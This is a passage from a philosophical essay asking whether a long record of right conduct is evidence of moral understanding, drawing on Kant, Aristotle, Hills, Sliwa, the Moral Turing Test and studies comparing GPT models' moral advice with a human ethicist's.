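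Floridi and Sanders start from the same difficulty and go further. They object that to require mental states of a moral agent is to assume a privileged access to its mind that nobody can guarantee in practice. Johansson keeps the requirement and lets outward signs satisfy it, whereas Floridi and Sanders drop it. Their "mind-less morality" uses a more abstract description of agents, which leaves out much of what is peculiar to adult human beings. As Behdadi and Munthe set out their conditions, an agent must:

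- interact with its environment;
- be able to change itself and its interactions without immediate outside influence;
- be able to change how it does this in light of what happens.

These conditions don't require the agent to do anything right. A carer who learned from experience how to steal from patients without being noticed would meet all of them. We can use the conditions to tell which beings can be sources of good or evil, but not which of them understand anything.

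### Is the comparison with other people fair?

We have evidence about people besides their conduct, so the argument from other minds rests on a premise that isn't quite true. I know that the carer has a brain much like mine. As a child she probably heard adults ask how she would like it if someone did that to her. If I have known her for long, I may also know what changed her mind about things. When she acts well, the simplest explanation is that she does it in much the way I do when I see the point of an action. Danaher suspects that we first linked minds to behaviour by starting from our own experience, although he says that we cannot rely on that experience as evidence about other beings.

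This background matters because it affects how likely someone is to have a good record without understanding. Suppose that half of all new carers understand what they are doing, and that everyone who does keeps a clean record for a year. On an ordinary ward, one in ten of the others also keeps a clean record, by luck or by copying. For a carer with a clean record, the odds are then ten to one in favour of understanding. Now suppose a second ward gives everyone the enormous manual, and nine in ten of those who don't understand keep a clean record by following it. The odds there are only ten to nine, so the same conduct is almost no evidence of understanding.

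*Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who says that if we can explain a robot's behaviour by its design and programming, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher answers that evolution and upbringing shape human beings too, and that a child whose parents had selected her genes would have the same moral status as any other. This is convincing about moral status, because how someone came to exist doesn't seem to affect what we owe her. But it can affect what her behaviour is evidence of. An examiner who learns that a candidate saw the answers beforehand will treat a perfect score as weaker evidence of understanding, even though the candidate has the same right to fair treatment as before.

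Only some parts of the background give good reason to doubt that someone understands. In another of Danaher's examples, you learn that your spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. He argues that it would be cruel to deny your spouse moral status on this account. It would also be odd to conclude from the unfamiliar material that your spouse had never understood why it was wrong to lie to you. But suppose doctors had instead found a radio receiver, through which somebody else had supplied every kind word for twenty years. You would then have good reason to doubt that your spouse understood much, even though the conduct had been exactly the same, because there would be a rival explanation for it.

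Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, turns this thought into a standard for machines. Lu agrees that in everyday life we credit people with morality on the basis of their behaviour, responsiveness to reasons and ability to justify and revise what they do, without direct access to their experience. But if an agent reliably gives correct moral judgements by applying rules imposed from outside, Lu credits it only with "moral conformity". To credit it with a morality of its own, we would need to see conduct that is not best explained by such rules.

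Lu illustrates the difference with two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive search and to evaluation functions that people had designed. AlphaGo and its successors learned partly by playing against themselves and found strategies in the game of Go that professionals then studied and adopted, so it was more natural to say that they had some insight into the game. The comparison is helpful, but Go has a winner, so players can see whether a program's strange move works. If a machine reached a strange moral verdict, people would have to judge its reasons, and they might disagree about whether the verdict was a new insight or a mistake.

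Parity with other people is therefore a fair demand if it means drawing the same conclusion from the same total evidence. It would be unfair to make a machine prove it has some inner quality when we have never asked a colleague to do so. But we can reasonably ask for more varied conduct from any agent, human or machine, whose good record could easily be explained another way. A supervisor who discovers the manual will want to see how the carer copes with a case that isn't in it.

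### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges who question it cannot tell its answers from a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that the moral version restricts the conversation to morality. An artificial agent that the judges could not tell from a human would count as morally intelligent by some definitions.

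The test's inventors noticed that a machine could fail because its answers were too good. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which set of answers is more moral instead of guessing which came from the machine. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human being. This removes the penalty for being better than people, but a machine can pass by being slightly better than someone with poor judgement.

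Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject imitation as a basis for evaluating machines because it leaves the evaluation open to deception and lets poor reasoning through. They propose verification instead, which requires engineers to design transparent systems that explicitly represent how they apply norms in reaching a decision. This would be a better basis for trusting a machine on a ward, since an inspector could find out which norm it had used. It is less clearly a test of understanding, because a carer who looks up what to do in a manual is also transparent about how she decides, whether or not she understands why it is right.

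Another objection, from Thomas and Hussain (2023) in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, is that the test measures how well an agent converses about morality, not whether it performs morally significant actions. An amoralist who can explain exactly why a remark was cruel would do well, and a kind person of few words might do badly. This is a serious fault in a test of goodness, but less serious in a test of understanding, since explaining why something is wrong is one of the things we expect of a person who understands it. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as a sufficient test of whether an artificial intelligence acts morally, not of whether it understands why actions are right or wrong.

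Aharoni and colleagues ran both versions in a simplified form, without conversation. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten actions was or was not wrong. Some actions harmed someone, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best student answers and paired each with the first answer the language model GPT-4 gave. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair without being told that a computer had written any of them, and only seven guessed that an AI was involved.

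The participants slightly preferred GPT-4's answers, so it passed by the comparative standard. The median was 1.4 on a scale where 0 means no overall preference and 10 means preferring GPT-4 in every pair. Its lead was largest for intelligence, at 3, and smaller for virtue, trustworthiness and fairness, at 1 each. There was no clear difference in compassion.

The computer failed the original test. When Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent identified it more than half the time. Many mentioned word choice and length as differences between the answers, and the computer's were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. The researchers suggest that the quality of its answers may also have given it away. If so, it failed in the way that the comparative test was meant to prevent.

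Because undergraduates are a modest standard, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised skepticism about such comparisons because the questions people send to the column are so difficult.

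Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's. Their participants were business students, members of the public, and a panel of academics and clergy, who might be harder to impress than ordinary readers. They used only columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing so that style would not determine which advice participants preferred. Participants who had to choose preferred the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

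### What a preference is evidence of

These results are good evidence of moral performance. A model that regularly missed what was at stake in a dilemma would be unlikely to do this well against a professional ethicist, especially with readers who think about ethics for a living. The results also show that a machine's moral advice need not be obviously crude.

It is harder to tell how much of the preference concerns the moral content. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the ratings in their study to style. In their robbery example, the student says the man "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 refers to violating the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. GPT-4's answer sounds more like ethics, but the student saw perfectly well what was wrong. Meincke and colleagues' precautions make style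 a less likely explanation of their result, though a sample of someone's prose won't remove every difference in polish.

Readers also respond to who they think is speaking. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed people justifications written by humans and by older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with a more advanced one. They agreed less with judgements they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53.2 per cent of choices favoured the human expert when labels showed who had written the advice, compared with 46.3 per cent without labels. A label doesn't improve an argument, so people's willingness to accept moral advice is at best a rough measure of its quality.

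Even a perfectly fair reader may be wrong about what is right. A panel from the callous ward, for example, would prefer advice that suited the ward. Maier, quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, warns that compelling answers from language models are not necessarily sounder. Maier and colleagues found that the models favoured doing nothing over acting even more than people do, and that they had a bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people did not show. Someone who read a single well-written answer could not notice either tendency, because each shows up only across many cases.

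Even if the readers are fair and right about morality, they are still judging a text. If the carer copied out one of Appiah's columns and handed it in as her own, they might rightly rate it very highly. The column would be good evidence that somebody understood the dilemma, but to find out whether the carer did, the readers would have to ask her about a case Appiah had never discussed.

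## Can someone reliably do right for reasons that have nothing to do with morality?

Testing a carer on a new dilemma would reveal whether she had copied her earlier answer from Appiah, but not whether she acts for moral reasons. She might work out every case for herself and then do the right thing because a patient's rich family has promised her a bonus. If someone could go on like this indefinitely, she could have a good record while being completely indifferent to morality.

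### Doing just acts justly

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, raises the problem by contrasting virtue with the arts. A well-made pot is good whatever the potter was thinking, but someone who does a just act has not necessarily acted justly. For that, he requires three things of her:

- She must know what she is doing.
- She must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
- She must act from a firm and unchangeable character.

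A carer who hands a patient the right tablet thinking it is a mint does not know what she is doing. If she hands it over only because an inspector is on the ward, she is not choosing the act for its own sake. If she does so only on cheerful days, she lacks a settled character. A long and varied record of right acts makes ignorance and passing moods unlikely explanations. It does much less to rule out a wish to please the inspector, especially if the inspector is always there.

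The contrast also limits what we can conclude from the comparison with skill. Aristotle says that the arts require only knowledge, whereas for virtue knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions count for everything. A cook who thinks only of her wages may still be an excellent cook, but a carer who is kind only for her wages is not a kind person. Moral understanding, however, may be more like skill than virtue in this respect. The cook's interest in money gives us no reason to doubt that she understands sauces, so the carer's interest in money may not show that she fails to understand why patients should be told the truth.

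The same passage offers the hypothesis some support. Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, and he compares those who prefer theorising to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but ignore his orders. If right conduct helps to form a just character, a long record of right conduct is some evidence of that character, though how strong the evidence is depends on what the person was practising. Someone who has charged fair prices for ten years to attract customers may mainly have got better at judging what attracts them.

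### The honest shopkeeper

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a merchant who charges inexperienced customers, even children, the same fixed price as everyone else. This conforms to duty, but it is not enough to show that he acts from duty, because in a busy market his own advantage requires it. He does it out of self-interest. Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper like this with one who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. In Kant's view, only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

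Whether anyone could tell two such men apart from their conduct depends on who comes into the shop:

| Situation | What pays | Merchant honest on principle | Merchant honest for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child buys sugar in a crowded shop | Honesty, because other customers would notice | Charges the usual price | Charges the usual price |
| A regular customer pays too much by mistake | Honesty, because she checks her change at home | Returns the difference | Returns the difference |
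| A traveller who does not know the prices comes in alone | Cheating, because he will never find out | Charges the usual price | Overcharges |
| A supplier delivers an extra crate and loses the paperwork | Cheating, because nobody will miss it | Reports it | Keeps it |
| A stranger asks the way to the station | Neither | Takes care to get it right | Has no reason to take care |

In a town without travellers or careless suppliers, the second merchant's record might match the first's, however long the records were. If one customer in two hundred is a lone traveller, the second merchant has about a 37 per cent chance of serving two hundred customers without meeting one, and less than a 1 per cent chance of serving a thousand. A long record is therefore good evidence of honesty only if the merchant could sometimes have profited by cheating.

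Even then, observers may miss the evidence. The merchant overcharges the traveller because nobody will find out, so the occasions that would distinguish him from an honest man are the least likely to be recorded. An inspector could pose as a traveller, but a merchant who saw through the disguise would charge her the usual price.

### From conduct to dispositions

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that this merchant was never reliable, because he would have cheated a traveller if one had come. This answer fits Kant's own complaint that without a moral motive, conformity to the moral law is "only contingent and precarious", because other motives produce right actions now and then but wrong ones more often. The complaint would not apply to someone whose other motives never led him to act wrongly.

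Suppose a town has an inspector who sees every sale, never makes a mistake and fines dishonest merchants twice what they gained. Honesty now pays with the traveller and the extra crate too. A merchant who cares only about money would do right in every situation that could arise there, at least when money is at stake.

To exclude this merchant, the defender has to consider situations the merchant will never meet. If the inspector stopped watching, he would start to cheat, even though he would owe his customers the same as before. If the inspector began fining merchants for serving a despised minority, he would turn those customers away. A principled merchant would do the opposite in both cases. Semler similarly holds that an agent who is responsive to moral reasons has "regulative control", which means partly that she would decide differently if different moral reasons were salient. For instance,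 someone dividing money between two people might change the shares after learning that one had stolen from the other. If acting for moral reasons consists partly in having such dispositions, the defender's answer already takes account of motive.

One problem with this answer is that if the inspector is always present, nobody can observe what the merchant would do without her. A critic can also point out that we chose the extra situations because they would reveal why he is honest, which suggests that his reasons were what mattered.

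Most selfish aims would favour the wrong action in some possible situations, even if only strange ones. For example, a man who wants only pleasure might find doing right more pleasant than anything else. But someone could offer him a pill that would give him slightly more pleasure while he cheated. If he takes it, his self-interest has led him to do wrong, and if he refuses, he must want something besides pleasure.

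A harder case is a woman who does right purely from fear of hell. Suppose that God exists necessarily, commands only what is right and punishes all disobedience, and that she could never lose her faith. Her interest and her duty would then coincide in every possible situation, yet fear of hell seems a different reason from concern for the people she helps. A defender of the hypothesis must either deny that such a case is possible or accept that her fear doesn't count against her understanding.

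This may not be very hard to accept. If a voice tells her what to do each time, she needs no understanding, but that is because she defers to the voice, and it would be just as true if she obeyed out of love. If she has to work out the commands for herself, she must notice whom an action would hurt, what she has promised and which matters more. To stay safe, she would have to become good at seeing what makes actions right. Similarly, a confidence trickster who has to pass for honest among honest people may understand honesty better than they do. A merchant with one fixed price, by contrast, hardly needs to think about fairness. A selfish motive is evidence against understanding mainly when the person also has an easier way to get the right answer.

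### Who deserves credit for doing right?

Philosophers have mostly discussed these motives in connection with moral worth. *From duty for the right reasons* (2018) defines a morally worthy action as one that is right, or close enough, and whose motive makes it no accident that it is right. Philosophers broadly agree on this definition, but not on which motives qualify.

Kant describes a friend of humanity who helps people because he enjoys spreading joy, and denies that this help has true moral worth, however amiable it is. He compares the man's sympathy to the love of honour, which deserves praise when it happens to lead to something good, but not esteem. If grief destroyed the man's sympathy, and he overcame his numbness to help someone solely from duty, his action would have moral worth for the first time.

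The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenges this kind of view with Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, can't do it when the chance comes, and blames himself for being weak and wicked. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because his time with Jim on the river has made him see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, even though Huck never draws that conclusion. Julia Markovits defends a general principle of this kind, that an action has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

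Sliwa (2016) requires the agent to care about doing what is right and to know that her action is right. Huck cannot meet this condition because he thinks he is doing wrong. Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, also opposes the popular view that good people simply respond to whatever makes actions right. She argues that someone who responds to those features without thinking about doing right does the right thing by accident. A florist who arranges flowers by colour and happens to reproduce the French flag has placed every flower deliberately but has not made a flag on purpose. In the same way, Huck intends to help Jim, but he does the right thing by accident.

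The comparison with the florist seems unfair to Huck. Her reasons have nothing to do with France, whereas Huck is moved by the same thing that makes his action right. In *One Desire Too Many*, Howard objects that the argument from accident misunderstands how moral worth is related to luck, and he thinks it gives no reason to doubt the view that virtue does not include a desire to do right as such. Cunningham looks for a third position, the Know How View, which gives credit to an agent whose action expresses her knowledge of how to respond to moral reasons. This brings the debate back to the model of skill.

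The shopkeeper may know what honesty requires and not care, whereas Huck cares about Jim but is wrong about what morality requires. If Huck has some moral understanding, it shows in his actions rather than his beliefs, which should encourage a defender of the hypothesis. But Huck is not reliable, since he nearly gives Jim up and might not have helped a slave he had never met.

A more reliable Huck might help everyone he ought to help while believing every time that he is committing a sin. On the constitutive version, he has moral understanding even though almost all his moral judgements about his own actions are false, which is hard to accept. A defender could fall back on the version that also requires an agent to give the right reasons, which this Huck could not do. Or she could say that he understands people's claims on him and is mistaken only about the word "wrong". That reply is more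 plausible if he can explain why Jim's fear matters than if he merely cannot bring himself to betray Jim.

Moral worth does not guarantee moral understanding either, since a carer who wants to do right can meet Sliwa's condition for moral worth by deferring to a trusted colleague.

Moral worth also belongs to a particular action, and what the agent would have done on other occasions seems a poor reason to deny her credit for it. If a carer stays late to comfort a frightened patient, she seems to deserve credit even if she would have gone home had there been football on television. Yet the more easily something would have sent her home, the more her good action looks like luck. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither Kantians nor their rivals can adequately account for both intuitions, because an action is non-accidentally right only if the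 agent would also have done right in other circumstances. She concludes that we need to reconsider which kind of accident matters. The equivalence hypothesis avoids this conflict because moral understanding is a lasting feature of an agent, so what the carer would do on other evenings clearly bears on whether she has it.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) apply the objection from motive to autonomous weapons, which operate without direct human control. One of their arguments is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of principles, as McDowell held, and that a programmed machine can only follow such a list. Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), replies that a machine might infer its own principles from sample cases, or that engineers might emulate a human brain. Later developments support his suggestion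 about learning, since the language models that outscored Appiah did not depend on a programmer's complete list of moral principles. Semler adds that if the problem is that morality can't be codified, it lies in how people program machines, not in the machines' lack of consciousness.

In their other argument, Purves and his colleagues grant that a machine might choose its targets as well as a good soldier. They argue that it still would not act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires mental states that a machine lacks, such as a belief together with a desire, or the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of an action. They compare the machine with a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but follows all the rules. Most people would be reluctant to send him, even if he never shot anyone a decent soldier would have spared.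 They conclude that there is a serious moral reason against using autonomous weapons, although other considerations can outweigh it.

Danaher imagines a machine that cannot use moral reasons but selects morally inappropriate targets only 5 per cent of the time. A soldier with sound moral judgement selects them 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and makes mistakes about the facts. The difference of fifteen wrong targets in every hundred is a strong argument for using the machine as a weapon, but it doesn't show that the machine understands why those targets are wrong.

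Young argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) that if a machine cannot act for reasons, it cannot act for bad ones. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but not certain to, so Young thinks the machine is in this respect morally preferable to anyone but an ideal soldier. This reply works well against the example of the racist, since his hatred is what disturbs us. Purves and his colleagues also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by moral reasons and therefore closer to the machine. But our unease about him may come from doubts about what he would do if the rules changed, in which case it is about his dispositions.

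*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the argument relies on an incoherent idea of these weapons. It is odd to say that a machine really decides whom to kill but does so for no reason. If it decides nothing, the relevant motives are those of the people who built and sent it.

Semler denies that machines must lack the necessary mental states. If an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and helps the stranger because of this, it acts for a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, similarly argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle have the capacity for a sense of justice. They do not think that today's systems have the capacities that personhood requires, or that later ones will develop them unless people design them to. Purves and Jenkins, with Michael Skerker,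 have since raised a different objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*: artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. This challenges the hypothesis more directly than the argument about motive does, because a machine could lack the right motive and still have moral understanding.

Giving a machine moral motives might also make it less reliable. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a machine would deserve moral praise only if it followed moral rules because it endorsed them, not because it feared punishment or was hardwired to obey. But a machine that could endorse rules could also reflect on them, find them incomplete or incoherent, and deliberately break them, so he concludes that it would not reliably act in accordance with moral standards. That follows only if the standards are sound. Breaking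 a bad rule may be the right thing to do, since a machine that always obeys it will reliably do wrong.

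## What does moral understanding consist of?

A machine that always obeyed a good rule would do the right thing, and so would a carer who always obeyed a good supervisor, but neither would need to understand why the rule or the supervisor was right. If that understanding is just more knowledge, the carer might acquire it by listening to her supervisor for long enough. If it is a set of abilities, she will probably need practice, but other people will be able to watch her use them, which seems promising for the equivalence hypothesis.

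### The road to Larisa

In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both bring their followers to the town, so he concludes that true opinion guides action just as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always succeed, whereas a man with true opinion will succeed only sometimes. Socrates answers that someone whose opinion is always right will always be right too.

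Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which supposedly ran away unless their owners fastened them. True opinions do good while they stay, but they tend to escape until a person ties them down with "causal reasoning" ("an account of the reason why" in the translation in Haslanger's handout for students, *Text Analysis Presentation*). Once tied down, they last, and Socrates calls them knowledge. *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* argues that it is more charitable to read him as describing understanding.

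If the only fault of true opinion is that it doesn't last, Socrates has not found a counterexample to the hypothesis. A carer who would stop telling patients the truth as soon as a confident colleague objected was never reliable. But an opinion can last without an account of the reason why. The carer might be too stubborn to listen to her colleague, or a supervisor might correct her whenever she wavers.

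Socrates also says that statesmen such as Themistocles could not make others become like them, because they governed by true opinion rather than knowledge. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing what they are saying. Presumably, if Themistocles had grasped why his policies were right, he could have taught somebody else to govern. But teaching can be observed just as governing can, so the knowledge he lacked would have shown in something he did.

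### Acting well on someone else's word

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Sara, who is very bad at reaching true moral judgements by herself but has reliable advisers. She willingly defers to them and generally acts rightly as a result. Suppose Sara is a carer who telephones an adviser about every decision. He gives instructions such as "tell him" or "don't wash her yet" but never explains them. Sara does as he says, and her patients have no grounds for complaint.

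*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) uses "pure moral testimony" to mean a moral claim that someone passes on without reasons. Many philosophers find it odd for an adult to settle moral questions by trusting such testimony, although nobody minds if she takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. One explanation is that a person cannot know a moral truth without access to the reasons for it. Hills rejects this because I can understand what you mean when you say a remark was unkind, and learn from you that it was, without knowing why.

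Deference is not always a fault. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. The women he knows can recognise subtler cases, but he often cannot see their reasons. Jones thinks he should have trusted their judgement. He would probably have acted better if he had, but he would still have needed to ask them about the next case.

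The philosopher Robert Howell thinks the trouble with deference is its effect on character. If Sara defers, she may learn that she should help someone but feel no inclination to do so, and the belief may be unconnected to anything else she thinks. Hills answers that a moral intuition can be just as isolated. Someone might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable, even though this belief is unconnected to her other moral views.

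Hills's own explanation is that people who defer are not using moral understanding. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one. She also denies that an action has moral worth if the agent did it only because somebody told her it was right. Julia Markovits disagrees. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason, I seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to say what the doctor has that I lack. Even if Markovits is right about moral worth, the doctor understands why the medicine is the right one and I don't.

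### Hills's six abilities

Hills set out her account of moral understanding in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) and developed it in a later paper, "Understanding Why". She says that a person who understands why something is right or wrong must grasp the reasons, and that this grasp is a set of six abilities. She thinks each ability is necessary, and suspects that together they may be sufficient, as long as the person is correct about both the verdict and the reason for it.

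Suppose a carer promises a patient that she will sit with him on Thursday, when the doctor brings his test results. He tells his daughter that she needn't make the journey. On Thursday the carer goes to a concert without telling him, and he hears the news alone. The verdict is that she was wrong to break her promise. The reason is that he had relied on her word and she let him down for an evening out. A colleague who understood why this was wrong would be able to do the following:

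1. Follow someone else's explanation. When the daughter says "I would have come if she hadn't promised", the colleague sees what this has to do with the carer's being in the wrong.
2. Explain it in her own words. She might say "he made his plans around her, and she behaved as if she'd only said maybe".
3. Get from the reason to the verdict. If she hears about the arrangement, the daughter and the concert, she can conclude for herself that the carer acted wrongly.
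4. Get from the reason to the verdict in a similar case. Suppose the carer had stayed away because her own son was in hospital, and had found someone to take her place. The colleague would conclude that she had probably done nothing wrong.
5. Get from the verdict to the reason. If she knows what happened and hears that the carer was wrong to go, she picks out the patient's reliance on the promise and not the price of the ticket.
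6. Get from the verdict to the reason in a similar case. On hearing that another carer did nothing wrong when she missed a promised game of cards, the colleague can explain that the patient had wanted to sleep and had released her from the promise.

Hills uses the list to separate understanding why from knowing why. In her example, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But Eleanor can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers treat better. She lacks at least the fourth ability, and Mary can't give it to her just by telling her things. Like Annas, who thinks people acquire virtue by giving and receiving reasons, Hills gives explanation a central role.

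### Sliwa's alternative

Sliwa thinks that understanding why something is wrong is just knowing enough about why it is wrong. On her view, Mary and Eleanor are in the same kind of mental state, but Mary knows more. She knows that farming could be cruel because stalls are crowded, calves lose their mothers or slaughter is painful, and she knows which of these things happen. Eleanor knows only that something of this sort happens. How much someone knows, in Sliwa's sense, depends on which possibilities she can distinguish and rule out. How much is enough depends on the context, just as a drawer can count as empty although it contains more than an empty vacuum chamber.

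Sliwa also distinguishes particular achievements of understanding from the capacity for them, as we distinguish seeing that an apple is red from having colour vision. A person who has read misleading reports about the death penalty may fail to understand why it is wrong, although she would understand with better evidence. Sliwa defines the capacity of moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge, or to know right from wrong. People may exercise it through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotional response.

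Hills argues that understanding does not require knowledge. In her example, a school hands out history textbooks that are nearly all inaccurate, and by chance you get the only accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks that you understand why he was evil but don't know why, because you got the accurate book by luck.

Sliwa replies that you have exercised your capacity for understanding without achieving an instance of it. Similarly, a woman might look at an apple-shaped box and believe there is a red apple in front of her. If the box happens to contain one, her belief is true and she has used her eyes, but she hasn't seen the apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil". Hills thinks this sentence is merely unusual, but unusual sentences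 often sound fine, as Sliwa shows with one about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles.

The textbook example has a moral counterpart in a carer who happened to train on the one good ward in a town where the staff on almost every other ward are callous. If Hills is right that this sort of luck doesn't matter, we can tell whether the carer understands by looking at what she can do now. If Sliwa is right, we may also need to ask how easily she could have ended up with the wrong views, which may not be clear from her conduct today.

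### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa mainly objects that Hills's list is too narrow. She imagines Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and does the right thing in every situation because she responds to whatever matters in it. When pressed for an explanation, Julie says only that what she did was right, or perhaps that refusing would have been unkind. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding, and contrasts her with philosophers who reason very well about fairness but fail to notice unequal treatment of women in front of them.

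Sliwa answers the objection that Julie would be a useless adviser by imagining a friend who asks her how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie asks who else will be there and how these rows usually develop, until the friend notices a way to calm things down that she hadn't considered. Julie does this without lecturing her friend or telling her what to do.

This answer helps Hills more than Sliwa intends. To ask those questions, Julie has to know which facts would make a difference. Calling a refusal unkind is also an explanation, though a short one. Julie therefore seems to have most of the abilities Hills describes, in a modest form, but she lacks fluency. If she could not tell a good explanation from a silly one when her friend offered both, it would be much less obvious that she had deep understanding.

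Sliwa's other example is George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. As the prisoner walked to the gallows, he stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell realised for the first time, without reasoning his way to it, "what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man". Sliwa argues that experience often teaches people things about a wrong that a description could not, and can make them quicker to recognise the same wrong elsewhere. Some accounts go further and count emotion as part of understanding itself.

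The example is strong evidence that people can come to understand something without reasoning about it. It is weaker evidence that they can understand something without being able to explain it, because Orwell's essay explains very well what he had come to understand. Hills can say that Orwell acquired the abilities through the incident with the puddle and used them when he wrote the essay.

Croce connects Julie with a dispute about moral exemplars, the exceptionally good people whom others admire and want to imitate. He argues that Linda Zagzebski, who builds a moral theory on such people, can't stay neutral about how much reasoning goodness involves, as she claims to. If full virtue requires an ability to explain oneself, Julie is at best partly virtuous, which is an odd thing to say of someone we admire so much. If it doesn't, Julie can be what Julia Driver calls an expert practitioner,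 who responds to moral reasons but may be unable to spell them out. Croce concludes that Zagzebski's theory fits better with the second view, partly because we admire exemplars mostly for their actions.

That seems right about exemplars, but our admiration is a poor guide to how much they understand. We might admire Julie's patience with a difficult patient just as much if she had no idea why he was difficult. What other people learn from her is better evidence. If her friends also get better at noticing what matters, she has done something that Themistocles apparently could not.

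### Can understanding come from being told?

If understanding is just a large amount of knowledge, Sara's adviser could seemingly give it to her by telling her enough. Croce thinks this is a problem for Sliwa. In his example, an ethics scholar tells a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. She also describes every other reason someone might give, and explains how plagiarism can be theft even though nothing material is missing. The student trusts her and believes it all. Croce argues that the student may now know a great deal and still not see how the reasons support the verdict, like a patient who accepts on trust his doctor's account of how acid reflux makes asthma worse.

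Sliwa answers that believing what someone says does not always give us the speaker's knowledge. Suppose that Sara has never thought about disability, and a trustworthy friend tells her that a remark was "ableist". Sara may learn that the sentence is true and that it is some kind of criticism, but not what is wrong with the remark. Similarly, the student may know only that his teacher has said something true about stealing. Sliwa would say that if he knew everything his teacher knows, he would share her understanding.

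This makes the disagreement between Hills and Sliwa smaller than it first appears. Sliwa can call understanding a matter of knowledge because the knowledge she requires is hard to get. Someone who had it could draw distinctions and answer questions about new cases, as Hills requires. But Hills thinks understanding consists of these abilities, while Sliwa thinks people have them because of what they know.

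Croce himself takes a middle position. He distinguishes the information in an explanation from the hearer's grasp of it, and argues that a hearer with enough background may grasp an explanation simply by making sense of the words. If the student already knows that an idea can belong to someone, one sentence may be enough. Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, also argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when the hearer cooperates with the speaker instead of simply deferring.

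None of this gives Sara much understanding as long as she hears only verdicts. Sliwa says that Sara would need at least some moral sense to choose good advisers, since she would have to recognise kindness and sincerity in them, and there is no official certificate of moral reliability. But if the hospital chose the adviser for her, she could do the right thing for years with almost no moral understanding, on both Sliwa's account and Hills's. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Sara is not reliable, because she would not know what to do if the telephone broke. If the telephone could never break, the defender would have to credit her good record to the arrangement with the adviser rather than to her.

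### Reasons for acting

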